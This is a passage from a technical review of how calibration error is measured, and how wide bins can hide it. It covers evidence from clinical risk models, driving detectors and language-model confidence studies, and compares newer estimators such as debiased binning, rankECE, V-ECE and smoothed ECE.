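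*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that no measure can both limit the loss of everyone who acts on exact probabilities and approach zero on large samples from every calibrated model. If all the predictions in a sample are different, each confidence value has only one outcome, so a better action always seems available in hindsight.

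Rossellini and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing a user's decisions only with those based on corrections that never reverse the order of the forecasts. This excludes unreasonable rules, such as carrying an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. To compute their cutoff calibration error, they multiply the average gap in every possible range of confidence by that range's share of cases, then take the largest absolute value. The loss relative to any order-preserving correction is at most twice this value.

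In the original example, the cutoff error is 0.01, because half of the cases have a confidence of 0.98 and a gap of −0.02. Over two million cases, this equals exactly the 20,000 extra errors. A developer can use the measure to detect these errors without knowing the threshold in advance, which would help when each customer chooses their own.

Bairaktari and colleagues object that considering only order-preserving corrections misses some kinds of miscalibration. In their experiments, the cutoff error stopped tracking the loss when the best correction reversed the order of some predictions. They instead have users round each probability to a fixed grid and act on the rounded value. The loss is then at most twice a version of binned ECE that compares each bin's accuracy with the rounded probability. Their own measure uses a similar principle but needs less data for the same precision.

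With 15 bins, both 0.94 and 0.98 round down to 0.933. This version of ECE is 0.053 instead of 0. The guarantee holds, but a system with a threshold of 0.97 would hand every case to a person unless its confidence was exactly 1. For that threshold to be useful, the system would need a finer grid, such as steps of 0.01, which requires about a million test cases under the plain cube-root rule.

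## What do studies in medicine, driving and language models show?

Most clinical studies can collect far fewer than a million test cases, and their test sets often hold hundreds or a few thousand patients. The plain cube-root rule allows ten bins only for test sets of about 1,000 patients or more, so on smaller ones the bias from noise in the usual bins may exceed the error they hide.

### Two studies of clinical models

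In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested a method for auditing whether clinical risk models work equally well for different groups of patients. They simulated 12,000 patients for each of 16 diseases and divided them by characteristics such as income, insurance and race. This gave 1,248 combinations of disease and patient group, with a median of only 308 test patients per group.

They calculated each group's ECE with ten equal-width bins and with ten equal-mass bins. The average ECE was 0.069 with equal-width bins and 0.076 with equal-mass bins. The two methods ranked the groups in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.96, and the same third of the characteristics were the worst calibrated under both. But for a single group, the choice of method could change ECE by as much as 0.069, so a hospital interested in one small group might reach a different conclusion depending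 on which method it used.

The audit is weak evidence about cancellation, because Roy and colleagues used ten bins throughout and much of the error they measured could be noise. In a group of 308 patients, an equal-mass bin holds about 31. If outcomes were as common there as in the simulation, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.05 by the earlier noise formula.

They also recorded the largest gap in any bin, which averaged 0.341 and ranked the characteristics rather differently from ECE (a correlation of 0.65). They recommend it as a supplement to ECE for models that predict death in hospital, because doctors use the probability itself when they plan intensive care or talk with families. But this measure is even noisier than ECE, since it counts every bin that holds at least one patient. If a bin's only patient has a stated risk of 0.75, the gap has to be 0.25 or 0.75,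 even for a perfect model.

Recalibrating the model separately for each insurance group lowered average ECE from 0.064 to 0.058. This is slightly smaller than the difference in ECE between the two kinds of bins, so a before-and-after comparison makes sense only with the same bins. Recalibration lowered ECE in 33 of 48 runs, but it reduced the difference in error rates between insurance groups in only 19. A lower ECE would therefore be poor evidence of a safer model for early warning of sepsis, where Roy and colleagues consider missed cases the main danger.

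Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, used data from real patients and did vary the number of bins. They trained models to recognize 25 conditions in intensive care patients. One model used only health records and another only chest X-rays, while three (MedFuse, MeTra and DrFuse) combined the two. These are their average ECEs, in percent:

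| Bins | Records only | MedFuse | MeTra | DrFuse | X-rays only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.07 | 1.85 | 2.08 | 2.42 | 9.26 |
| 10 | 1.42 | 2.08 | 2.32 | 2.54 | 9.41 |
| 15 | 1.64 | 2.30 | 2.55 | 2.76 | 9.55 |
| 20 | 1.84 | 2.41 | 2.67 | 2.87 | 9.59 |
| 50 | 2.81 | 3.26 | 3.47 | 3.62 | 10.01 |

The number of bins doesn't affect the order of the models, but it does affect the differences between them. MedFuse's ECE is 73% higher than the records-only model's with 5 bins, but only 16% higher with 50. The X-ray model's large error barely changes with the number of bins.

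Noise could explain most of the rise. For conditions about as common as these, a perfectly calibrated model whose predicted risks covered half the probability scale would have an ECE of about 1.1% with 5 bins and 3.3% with 50 when tested on 2,000 patients. The records-only model's results are close to both figures. A much larger test set would reduce the noise, so more of any rise would come from error that the wider bins had hidden.

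The researchers also calculated ECE separately for patients with and without a condition. For the records-only model, ECE among patients with the condition was 60.4% with 5 bins and 61.3% with 50. The researchers' main concern is that the low overall ECE conceals this severe miscalibration, and they conclude that the choice of bins doesn't explain it.

The second conclusion is right, but the first is doubtful. If 7% of patients have a condition and a model gives every patient a 7% risk, the model is perfectly calibrated. It is also 93% confident that each patient does not have the condition. It is wrong about every patient who does, so its calibration error is 93% in that group and 7% among the other patients. For gastrointestinal hemorrhage, which about 7% of the training patients had, the records-only model's errors were 91.6% and 6.9%, with an overall ECE of 0.58%. A calibrated model that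 is bad at finding the condition would produce almost exactly these numbers. They hardly depend on the bins because nearly all the errors in the first group are in the same direction.

The study does show that a low ECE doesn't make it safe to let a model choose which cases to hand over. The researchers had the models pass their most uncertain cases to an expert, then measured how well they ranked the remaining patients by risk. They used AUROC, the chance that a patient with the condition gets a higher predicted risk than a patient without it. For the records-only model, AUROC fell from 0.681 on all cases to an average of 0.625 across hand-over thresholds. The model was often confident about patients whose condition it had missed, so it kept those cases.

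Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised MedFuse's average AUROC after hand-over from 0.705 to 0.764, although the gains varied between conditions and were rarely statistically significant. It also raised MedFuse's ECE from 2.08% to 4.88%. Someone choosing between the two versions by ECE, with any of these numbers of bins, would probably have picked the one that was worse at handing over cases.

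### What clinical guidance asks for

Clinical developers who follow current statistical guidance would not rely on ECE alone. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, review 32 measures on behalf of STRATOS, an international initiative that publishes guidance on statistical methods. They describe ECE but leave it off their list of essential items, which are AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness and a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the disease. *The Lancet Digital Health* published the journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, in 2025.

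Their reasons overlap with the concern about wide bins. ECE depends on how the analyst groups patients, and patients with very different risks can end up in the same group. A single number also can't show that a model overestimates risk in one range and underestimates it in another, which is easy to see on a plot.

The guidance also explains two older summaries, the calibration intercept and the calibration slope. Both come from fitting a straight line on the log-odds scale:

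$$\log\frac{c(p)}{1-c(p)} = a + b\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here *p* is the predicted risk and *c*(*p*) is the observed risk. A slope *b* below 1 means that predictions are too extreme. The analyst estimates the intercept *a* with *b* fixed at 1, and a positive *a* means that the model underestimates risk on average.

Van Calster and colleagues illustrate these measures with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant. Of 894 women in the test data, 434 had a malignant tumor, 23% more than the model predicted. The slope was 0.93, close to ideal, but the intercept was 0.81, a clear sign that the model underestimated the risk of cancer. The average predicted risk was about nine percentage points too low, so binned ECE would be at least about 0.09 with any choice of bins. However, ECE would not show whether the predicted risks were too low or too high.

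The slope alone would have missed the problem. Stevens and Poppe (2018), in *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration*, found that 30 of 40 recent papers using the slope explicitly interpreted it as a measure of calibration. Even the slope and intercept together can miss miscalibration. The same equations define Platt scaling and this line, so a Platt-scaled model has an intercept of exactly 0 and a slope of exactly 1 on the data used to fit it, whatever over- and underconfidence remains.

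The calibration plot is then the main safeguard, but it can use wide bins too. According to Van Calster and colleagues, analysts typically divide patients into 5 or 10 equal-sized groups, and overestimates and underestimates can cancel within those groups as they do in ECE. A smooth curve avoids fixed groups, but its shape depends on the smoothing method.

Other clinical documents vary in what they request:

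- *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* explains that TRIPOD, a widely used reporting guideline, asks researchers to report calibration both as a graph and as a number, with confidence intervals. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, updated that guideline to cover machine learning.
- *TRIAGE*, a reporting framework for clinical AI, gives the calibration slope and the Brier score as its examples of calibration measures.
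- *Before the Clinic* (2025), a set of design principles for healthcare AI, lists ECE first, followed by the Brier score, calibration plots, and the slope and intercept.

Studies don't always follow the guidance. *External validation of a paediatric Smart triage model*, a study of children at two Kenyan hospitals, plotted outcomes for tenths of the predicted risk and accepted any slope of 0.7 or more as good calibration. It also used the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which checks grouped predictions against outcomes. Van Calster and colleagues call this test outdated because it can miss poor calibration in small studies, which have too little data, and flag trivial errors in very large ones.

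### Driving

The evidence for driving is more indirect. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) lists 82 measures, including a separate group for object detectors, which find and label things in an image. Lane, who works at the defence technology company QinetiQ, gives assurance of safety-critical systems as one reason to measure calibration.

If a car's detector gives an object in the road a 90% chance of being a plastic bag and a 10% chance of being a child, the car should brake because of the 10%. Lane notes more generally that the right action can depend on less likely outcomes with severe consequences. Top-label ECE leaves out these outcomes, as it does less likely diagnoses. A detector also assigns no confidence to a pedestrian it misses, so an error measured only on reported objects excludes these misses, which may be the most dangerous failures.

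The size of a test set is also hard to define for models that label every pixel of an image, because neighboring pixels tend to be right or wrong together. Such a model makes two million predictions on a single two-megapixel photograph, which would justify more than 100 bins under the cube-root rule. But a hundred photographs carry far less information than 200 million independent cases, so the usual noise formula makes the result look much more precise than it is.

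The number of bins made little difference in the earlier study of pixel-labelling models, but that study evaluated image labels, not a vehicle's decisions. To find out whether the number of bins affects road safety, researchers would need to vary it for a vehicle's detector and check whether this changes when the car brakes, slows down or switches to another sensor.

### Does it matter if researchers only compare models?

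Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that ECE can understate the true error. They argue that this shouldn't be a significant problem for their study because they are interested in differences between ECEs, not the exact size of each. Researchers could defend many model comparisons in the same way.

Whether it works depends on how much error the bins hide on each side. For two sets of predictions, A and B, the expected difference in binned ECE is

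$$\text{measured}_A - \text{measured}_B = (\text{true}_A - \text{true}_B) - (\text{hidden}_A - \text{hidden}_B) + (\text{noise}_A - \text{noise}_B)$$

The comparison is accurate only if the hidden error and the noise are about equal for both models. Suppose model A is overconfident by 0.015 on every prediction, and model B is the earlier model with confidences of 0.94 and 0.98. With 15 bins and unlimited data, A has an ECE of 0.015 and B has an ECE of 0. But B's true error is 0.02, so the model with the lower ECE is the less well calibrated one.

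The study's results support the defence fairly well. Steyvers and colleagues compared the internal confidence of three language models (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o) with the confidence of people who read the models' explanations. The people's confidence was much less well calibrated. On the multiple-choice questions, both the models and the people were mostly overconfident, so there was little underconfidence to cancel out the overconfidence in either group.

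Noise probably made the model look worse and narrowed the difference between its ECE and the people's. Each model answered only about 350 questions, so with ten bins even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.05. The people's ECE in the GPT-3.5 experiment came from 41 participants who rated 40 answers each. Several people rated the same answers, so these ratings are less informative than ratings of 1,640 separate questions would be, but the people's ECE should still be no noisier than the model's.

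Under the earlier smoothness assumption, cancellation in 15 equal-width bins can hide at most 0.033 of calibration error. If two models' ECEs differ by more than that, and noise is small, cancellation can't have reversed their order. In the intensive care study, the records-only model's ECE with 15 bins is 0.079 lower than the X-ray model's, a difference well above this limit. It is only 0.007 lower than MedFuse's, so the order of those two is much less certain, even though it stayed the same from 5 bins to 50. Dai and Wang's ranking of confidence scales also stayed the same when the bins changed, but the ranking of image classifiers in Minderer and colleagues' study did not.

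The defence is weakest for comparisons before and after recalibration, because recalibration can turn visible error into hidden error. It also fails when someone reuses the result for another purpose. A developer might compare five models, pick the one with the lowest ECE and quote that ECE to a hospital as evidence of reliability. The choice may have been sound, but the hospital needs to know how large the error is.

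Steyvers and colleagues' results also suggest that users of a chatbot may never benefit from its calibration. GPT-3.5's internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones reasonably well, with an AUROC of 0.751. People who read its explanations scored only 0.589, not much better than guessing, and longer explanations made them more confident but no better at spotting errors. In 82% of the multiple-choice responses, they gave the same answer as the model. A hidden error of 0.02 in the internal confidence hardly matters to people who never see that confidence, but it would matter more to software that uses the number to decide when to ask for help.

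### Who chooses the bins?

The freedom to choose the bins is a further problem when the person reporting ECE has an interest in the result. In *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions*, Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022) object that the choice is fairly arbitrary and "enables the analyst to fudge results", on purpose or by accident. They consider this especially troublesome for regulators who want one standard for everyone. In their example with 32,768 cases, versions of ECE that weight bins by width changed considerably with the number of bins. The researchers, from Meta, prefer measures that have no settings for the analyst to choose.

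Suppose a regulator required an ECE below 2% and let the developer choose the number of bins. In the intensive care results, MedFuse would pass with 5 bins, at 1.85%, and fail with 10, at 2.08%. The records-only model would pass with 20 bins and fail with 50. The X-ray model would fail with any number of bins from 5 to 50. Choosing the number of bins therefore helps most when a model is already close to the limit, and it can't hide probabilities that are consistently far too high or far too low.

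A critic could also use many bins to make a model look less reliable. With enough bins, noise alone would push a perfectly calibrated model's ECE over the limit, so the highest figure isn't necessarily the most accurate. Choices other than the number of bins also affect ECE. GPT-5.2's ECE, for instance, changed more with the type of bin than with the number.

This is an argument about what analysts could do, not evidence that any have done it. The much-criticized convention of 15 equal-width bins does have an advantage here, because a developer who has to use 15 bins can't try several numbers and report the lowest ECE. A regulator could keep that advantage and improve on the convention by setting the bins according to the size of the test set before anyone sees the results. Even then, developers could adjust the model to lower its ECE. Chidambaram and Ge brought 15-bin ECE close to zero by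 giving every prediction the same confidence, which would work just as well with any other number of bins.

### Documented failures

Few dispute that bad calibration can harm patients. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) warned in *Calibration* that poorly calibrated algorithms can mislead doctors and lead to harmful decisions. The claim that the number of bins caused an accident is much more specific, and the best-known failures of clinical algorithms have other explanations.

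Roy and colleagues describe two such failures. A widely used algorithm gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally ill white patients because it used the cost of past care as a stand-in for medical need. Finer bins would not have fixed this, because the algorithm was predicting the wrong thing. The second failure was a sepsis model used in many American hospitals. When independent researchers tested it on new patients, it was substantially worse at separating patients with and without sepsis than its developer had reported, and it missed a large share of cases at the recommended alert threshold. A more precise ECE from the developer's own data might not have revealed this problem.

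Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues show that a model can cause harm even when it stays well calibrated after deployment. If a model predicts that certain patients will do badly and doctors therefore withhold treatment, those patients may do badly as a result. The outcomes then match the predictions, so the model looks well calibrated with any number of bins.

These cases don't rule out a failure caused by wide bins, which would be hard to recognize. An investigator would need the original predictions and outcomes, not just the final ECE, to recalculate the error with finer bins. They would also have to show that the hidden overconfidence affected the cases that went wrong, and find a record that the developer or the hospital had relied on the original ECE.

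## Which estimators recover error that wide bins hide?

Narrower bins can reveal hidden error, but they also add noise. Several newer estimators try to remove the noise, the cancellation or both.

No estimator can recover this error in every case. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* adapts an earlier theorem showing that, for any estimator and any size of test set, there is some population on which the estimate of the squared L2 error is wrong by at least 0.125 on average. This holds for any model whose outputs cover a small range around 0.5. Every estimator therefore needs the calibration curve to be reasonably well behaved, and the methods differ in exactly what they assume about it.

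The earlier model with confidences of 0.94 and 0.98 is a useful test case, because 15 equal-width bins hide its entire error of 0.02.

### Subtracting the noise

The debiased binned error keeps the bins and subtracts an estimate of the noise from each. Meteorologists proposed it in 2012, and Kumar and colleagues later analysed how much data it needs. If bin *m* has *n*<sub>m</sub> of the *n* predictions, with accuracy *a*<sub>m</sub> and mean confidence *p*<sub>m</sub>, the estimate is

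$$\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\left[(a_m - p_m)^2 - \frac{a_m(1-a_m)}{n_m-1}\right]$$

In the earlier example of 100 calibrated predictions at 0.90, 87 right answers give a squared gap of 0.0009 and an estimated noise of 0.00114, so the bin contributes −0.00024. With 93 right answers, the squared gap is the same but the estimated noise is 0.00066, so the bin contributes +0.00024. These chance results now offset each other. If the total is negative, evaluators usually report 0.

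The correction reduces the number of test cases needed to use many bins. Kumar and colleagues calculate how many cases an evaluator needs to measure the squared calibration error of a binned model to within 50%. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this number grows in proportion to the number of bins without the correction, and to the square root of the number of bins with it. Going from 15 bins to 1,500 therefore takes 100 times as many cases without the correction, but only ten times as many with it.

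A perfectly calibrated model with confidences around 0.9, tested on 10,000 cases in 100 equal-mass bins, has an uncorrected squared calibration error of about 0.0009 from noise alone, or an apparent L2 error of 0.03. The debiased estimate averages 0 and typically differs from 0 by about 0.00013, equivalent to an L2 error of 0.011.

The theorem requires every bin to hold at least half the average share of predictions per bin. Equal-mass bins meet this condition if the data set used to choose their edges is large enough. Equal-width bins usually don't, because confidences cluster near 1.

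Subtracting noise doesn't recover errors that cancel within a bin. With 15 equal-width bins, the debiased error of the 0.94/0.98 model is still 0 on average, and the evaluator needs narrower bins to find the hidden error. The CIFAR-10 experiment that favored the debiased estimator didn't test this, because Kumar and colleagues had first limited the network to 10 or 100 possible outputs per class. Each output had its own bin, so errors couldn't cancel.

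The correction applies to the squared error. For the L1 error, which most papers report, Kumar and colleagues offer a heuristic correction that worked well in their experiments but has no proven guarantee.

### Letting the data choose the number of bins

The monotonic sweep, introduced in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, rests on the assumption that accuracy should not fall as confidence rises. It has four steps:

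1. Sort the predictions by confidence and divide them into two equal-mass bins.
2. Check whether accuracy falls from any bin to the next.
3. If it doesn't, repeat the check with three bins, then four, and so on.
4. When accuracy first falls, return to the previous number of bins and calculate binned ECE.

Noise usually stops the sweep before the bins become very small. If accuracy rises steadily, the difference between neighboring bins shrinks in proportion to 1/*K* as the number of bins *K* grows, while the noise in each bin grows in proportion to √(*K*/*n*). The two become similar in size when *K* is roughly proportional to the cube root of *n*, so the sweep should follow something like the cube-root rule, with a constant that depends on how steeply accuracy rises.

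The paper's argument for a rising curve is that training usually maximizes the likelihood of the observed outcomes, which with unlimited data should produce a model whose accuracy rises with its confidence. But unlimited data would also make a sufficiently flexible model perfectly calibrated, so the argument is less convincing for the imperfect networks that people need to measure. The paper's simulations can't test the assumption that the curve rises, because they use only rising curves.

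If accuracy falls as confidence rises, the sweep can miss the whole error. Suppose the model is right 97% of the time at a confidence of 0.94 and 95% of the time at 0.98. Its L1 error is 0.03, and two equal-mass bins would show all of it. But accuracy falls between those bins, so the sweep returns to a single bin, where the gaps cancel and the measured error is 0. A larger test set makes this result more certain. In the original example, where accuracy is 96% in both groups, about half of all test sets show a fall by chance and give an error near 0, and the rest give an L2 error of about 0.016 to 0.02.

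In the simulations, the sweep's estimates of the L2 error were off by 0.35 percentage points on average, compared with 0.50 for the debiased error with 15 equal-mass bins. Its advantage was largest on small test sets. For perfectly calibrated models, the debiased error was more accurate. Four bins or fewer would have been best for those models, but the sweep selected more, which made its estimates noisier.

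Cross-validation can choose the number of bins without assuming a rising curve. Kängsepp and colleagues show that binned ECE is equivalent to fitting a curve to the test set. In each bin, the curve is a straight line with slope 1, at the height that best fits the outcomes there, and ECE is the average distance between this curve and the stated confidences. The number of bins is then an ordinary setting that an evaluator can tune:

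1. Divide the test set into several parts.
2. For each candidate number of bins, fit the curve to all parts but one and measure how well it predicts the outcomes in the remaining part.
3. Repeat until every part has served once as the held-out part, and pick the number of bins with the lowest average prediction error.
4. Calculate ECE on the whole test set with that number.

Extra bins improve the held-out predictions only if they capture real differences between confidence and accuracy. For the 0.94/0.98 model, 17 equal-width bins would be enough, because the top bin then starts at 0.941 and separates the two groups. Correcting the two gaps lowers the average squared prediction error by 0.0004, and distinguishing that improvement from chance takes about 1,500 cases.

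Cross-validation doesn't remove the noise from the final estimate, which still uses the same outcomes to fit the curve and to measure its distance. Kängsepp and colleagues therefore apply Kumar and colleagues' noise correction in their experiments. Some cancellation can remain, because cross-validation rejects narrower bins when the extra noise would outweigh the improvement. For a model that is overconfident everywhere but by varying amounts, cross-validation may choose many bins when a single bin would measure the L1 error better.

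An evaluator can replace the bins with almost any recalibration curve. In Kängsepp and colleagues' experiments, smooth or rising curves fitted to the test set were typically closer to the true calibration curve than bins. However, rigid curves also miss some errors. A Platt curve, for example, misses the same ones as the calibration slope and intercept.

### Multiplying neighboring errors

A measure called rankECE, from *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, doesn't use bins. It starts from the residual of each prediction, which is the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) minus the stated confidence. Among predictions with the same confidence, the average residual equals the calibration gap *g*. Squaring each residual and averaging would give *g*² plus the noise of a single outcome, which is far larger. But if *Y* and *Y*′ are the outcomes of two separate cases with the same confidence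 *p*, their noise is independent and averages out of the product:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[(Y-p)(Y'-p)] = g(p)^2$$

Two predictions rarely have exactly the same confidence, so rankECE sorts the predictions and multiplies the residuals of neighbors. With *r*<sub>i</sub> as the residual of the *i*-th prediction in that order,

$$\text{rankECE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} r_i\, r_{i+1}$$

Here is the calculation for five predictions:

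| Confidence | Outcome | Residual | Product with the next residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | right | +0.40 | +0.120 |
| 0.70 | right | +0.30 | +0.060 |
| 0.80 | right | +0.20 | −0.180 |
| 0.90 | wrong | −0.90 | +0.855 |
| 0.95 | wrong | −0.95 | |

The products add up to 0.855, so rankECE is 0.171. A single bin would give a squared error of only 0.036, because the positive and negative residuals partly cancel. Five predictions are too few to prove anything, since rankECE would have been −0.009 if the last one had been right.

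On average, rankECE never exceeds the true squared L2 error. The expected product for neighbors with gaps *a* and *b* is *ab*, which is at most the average of *a*² and *b*². rankECE therefore underestimates the error when the gap changes a lot between neighbors. The paper proves that the average shortfall with *n* cases is at most (*V* + 1)/*n*, where *V* is the sum of the gap's rises and falls across the range of confidence. If *V* is 2, the average shortfall with 10,000 cases is at most 0.0003.

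The paper also compares rankECE with binning. For any set of *K* bins that divide the range into intervals, it proves that

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\text{rankECE}] \;\ge\; \text{binned squared error} - \frac{4K}{n}$$

The binned error here is the value with unlimited data. The last term accounts for pairs of neighbors on opposite sides of a bin edge and for predictions at the ends of each bin. With 15 bins and a million cases, this term is 0.00006, so rankECE can't do much worse than binning. With 10,000 cases it is 0.006, equivalent to an L2 error of 0.077, so the guarantee is of little use for a well-calibrated model.

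RankECE can recover much more error than wide bins when the calibration gap oscillates. Suppose a model's confidences are evenly spread over their range, and its calibration gap switches between +*c* and −*c* in *m* full cycles. The true squared error is *c*², but *K* bins recover at most *c*²*K*/*m*. With a gap of 0.2 and 100 cycles, the true value is 0.04, and any 15 bins give at most 0.006, however large the test set. With 10,000 test cases, rankECE averages at least 0.032. If there are far more cycles than test cases, rankECE also misses the error, because neighboring predictions no longer have similar gaps.

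In the paper's simulations, rankECE approached the true error quickly as the test set grew, even for oscillating curves. It also stayed close to the reference value for all four sentiment models described earlier. A repeat with Yelp reviews gave similar results.

These experiments compare rankECE with uncorrected binned error but not with the debiased version, which is the stronger alternative. They also report averages over 100 samples, so they show that rankECE has little bias but not how far a single estimate might be from the true value.

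A single rankECE estimate can be quite far off. By the paper's formula, chance moves it by about 0.09/√*n* for a perfectly calibrated model with confidences around 0.9. With 10,000 cases that is 0.0009, which is about seven times the scatter of the debiased error with 100 bins and equivalent to an L2 error of 0.03. With a million cases, it is equivalent to an L2 error of just under 0.01. RankECE doesn't require the evaluator to choose bins, but it needs a very large test set to measure the small errors that remain after recalibration.

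The scatter is smaller for language models that repeat a few round confidences. When predictions are tied, the paper recommends averaging over every possible order. Algebra shows that, for large groups of ties, the result nearly equals the debiased error with a separate bin for each confidence value.

A low rankECE also limits the harm to decisions. When a user chooses between two actions and an error carries a loss of at most 1, the paper bounds how much the user could gain from any correction that consistently rises or falls with confidence. Even if the expected rankECE is 0, the bound with 10,000 cases is 0.04 per case, which is too loose for a system that must almost never fail.

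### Measuring the gain from recalibration

Berta and colleagues define calibration error by how much recalibration could improve the predictions. Replacing every stated confidence with the true accuracy at that confidence would lower the average squared prediction error by exactly the squared L2 error. For the 0.94/0.98 model, changing every confidence to 0.96 lowers the average squared prediction error by 0.0004. Berta and colleagues construct a different scoring rule for which the improvement equals the L1 error, and their estimator, V-ECE, measures this improvement on held-out cases.

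For the L1 error, the procedure is fairly simple:

1. Divide the test set into five parts and fit a recalibration curve to four of them.
2. For each case in the remaining part, note whether the curve lies above or below the stated confidence.
3. Keep the residual (outcome minus confidence) as it is if the curve lies above, and reverse its sign if the curve lies below.
4. Repeat for the other parts and average all the results. If the average is negative, report 0.

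The result averages to the size of the calibration gap when the curve is on the correct side of the stated confidence, and to minus that size when it is on the wrong side. Mistakes in the curve can therefore only lower the expected estimate, so V-ECE is on average a lower bound on the true error. Replacing negative averages with 0 can push the estimate slightly above the true error, by no more than the sampling noise.

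The held-out cases are essential because a very flexible curve tested on the same outcomes it learned from would rise wherever the model happened to be right and fall wherever it was wrong. A perfectly calibrated model with a confidence of 0.9 would then appear to have an L1 error of 0.18. For a similar reason, an evaluator who tries many recalibration curves and reports the largest result loses the guarantee.

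The curve also has to be able to raise some confidences and lower others. Temperature scaling alone moves all top-label confidences of a two-class model in the same direction, so it would recover none of the error for the 0.94/0.98 model. By default, V-ECE starts with temperature scaling and then adds corrections from up to 100 small decision trees. This takes about 1.6 seconds per 1,000 cases on a laptop. The same fit gives separate estimates for overconfidence and underconfidence, which would both be about 0.01 for the 0.94/0.98 model with enough data.

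Berta and colleagues tested 17 estimators on the benchmark of 176 two-class models described earlier. Eight of the 17 were versions of V-ECE with different recalibration curves. These are results for the main methods, with the total size of the mistakes shown as a share of the total true error:

| Estimator | Target | Median estimate ÷ true error | Estimates that were too high | Total mistakes ÷ total true error |
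|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 equal-width bins | L1 | 1.33 | 88% | 34% |
| 15 equal-mass bins | L1 | 1.21 | 75% | 28% |
| V-ECE | L1 | 0.84 | 27% | 22% |
| 15 equal-width bins | squared L2 | 2.54 | 94% | 77% |
| 15 equal-mass bins | squared L2 | 1.39 | 66% | 38% |
| Debiased, 15 equal-width bins | squared L2 | 0.97 | 45% | 25% |
| V-ECE | squared L2 | 0.48 | 16% | 25% |

The figures come from the detailed table in the paper's appendix. The main text gives somewhat different figures. For the squared L2 error, it ranks V-ECE clearly above the debiased error, while the table shows no significant difference between them.

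The debiased estimator keeps the same 15 equal-width bins as the uncorrected one but removes the noise, and its typical estimate was almost exactly right. So for most of these models, 15 bins hid very little of the squared error, and noise was the main problem. The earlier caveats about the benchmark's fitted curves and small test sets still apply.

V-ECE recovered most of the L1 error but only about half of the squared error, which requires estimating the accuracy itself, not just whether it is above or below the model's confidence. A high V-ECE is good evidence of miscalibration, but a low one may just mean that the recalibration curve did not capture the miscalibration.

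Ordinary binned ECE was better than V-ECE for one purpose, ranking models by their L1 calibration error. Each dataset had eight models to rank, and the average correlation with the true ranking was 0.79 for 15 equal-width bins and 0.66 for V-ECE. Berta and colleagues explain that an overestimate shared by all the models doesn't change their order.

V-ECE has a clearer advantage when all the class probabilities matter, as with the less likely diagnoses that top-label ECE leaves out. Binning becomes impractical there because the number of combinations of probabilities grows quickly with the number of classes. On 168 models with 3 to 26 classes, V-ECE typically recovered 70% of the L1 error. The only existing alternative in the test, which estimates accuracy from nearby predictions, typically gave estimates more than twice the true value.

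### Smoothing instead of binning

Smoothed ECE, which Błasiok and Nakkiran introduced in 2024, replaces bins with overlapping bell curves. As Berta and colleagues describe it, the method places each residual at its confidence, spreads it over nearby confidences and adds up the absolute size of the result. The method also sets the width of the bell curve by searching for the width that equals the resulting error.

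The result tracks the distance from calibration rather than the true L1 error. This distance is the smallest average change to a model's outputs that would make them perfectly calibrated. In the earlier example of rain forecasts between 0.49 and 0.51, the L1 error is at least 0.49, but changing every forecast to 0.50 would make them calibrated with an average change of only 0.005.

Smoothed ECE therefore avoids the worst case for binning by treating that model as nearly calibrated. This is reasonable for a user who doesn't care about tiny differences in confidence, but smoothed ECE doesn't recover the hidden L1 error, because opposite gaps at nearby confidences still partly cancel. The 0.94/0.98 model gets a smoothed ECE of about 0.016. On the benchmark, smoothed ECE was above the true L1 error in 87% of cases, with a median of 1.43 times the true value, so noise affects it too.

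### Comparing the estimators

The table's last column gives the L1 or L2 error each method would estimate for the 0.94/0.98 model on a very large test set. For methods that measure squared error, it gives the square root.

| Estimator | Target | Direction of average bias | Settings to choose | 0.94/0.98 model (true error 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binned ECE, 15 equal-width bins | L1 or L2 | up from noise, down from cancellation | number and type of bins | 0 |
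| Debiased binned error, 15 equal-width bins | squared L2 | down from cancellation | number and type of bins | 0 |
| Monotonic sweep | L1 or L2 | up for well-calibrated models; down if accuracy falls as confidence rises | none | about 0 in half of test sets, otherwise 0.016 to 0.02 |
| Cross-validated bins | L1 or squared L2 | up from noise unless debiased, down from any remaining cancellation | type of bins, candidate numbers, number of parts | 0.02 |
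| rankECE | squared L2 | down if the gap changes quickly between neighbors | none | 0.02 |
| V-ECE | L1, squared L2 and others | down if the recalibration curve is poor; slightly up near zero | recalibration curve, number of parts | 0.02 |
| Smoothed ECE | smoothed error related to the distance from calibration | above the true L1 error on the benchmark, but can be far below it | none | about 0.016 |

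## Can a test set show that calibration error is below a safe limit?

To show that a model's calibration error is below a safe limit, a developer needs an upper bound, a figure that the true error is very unlikely to exceed. Most of the newer estimators tend to underestimate the error instead. rankECE and V-ECE are essentially lower bounds, so a low value from either can't support a safety claim. Upper bounds are harder to obtain, and for most models a useful one requires some assumption about the calibration curve.

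### Why no test set is large enough on its own

Suppose a method uses test results to calculate an upper bound on the calibration error of a model with a continuous range of outputs, and the bound is correct at least 95% of the time for every possible population. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that, at least 95% of the time, this bound is no lower than the average distance between confidence and outcome (1 or 0). For a perfectly calibrated model with confidences close to 0.9, that distance is about 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The model's true calibration error is 0, but the bound will be below this distance at most 5% of the time, even with ten billion test cases.

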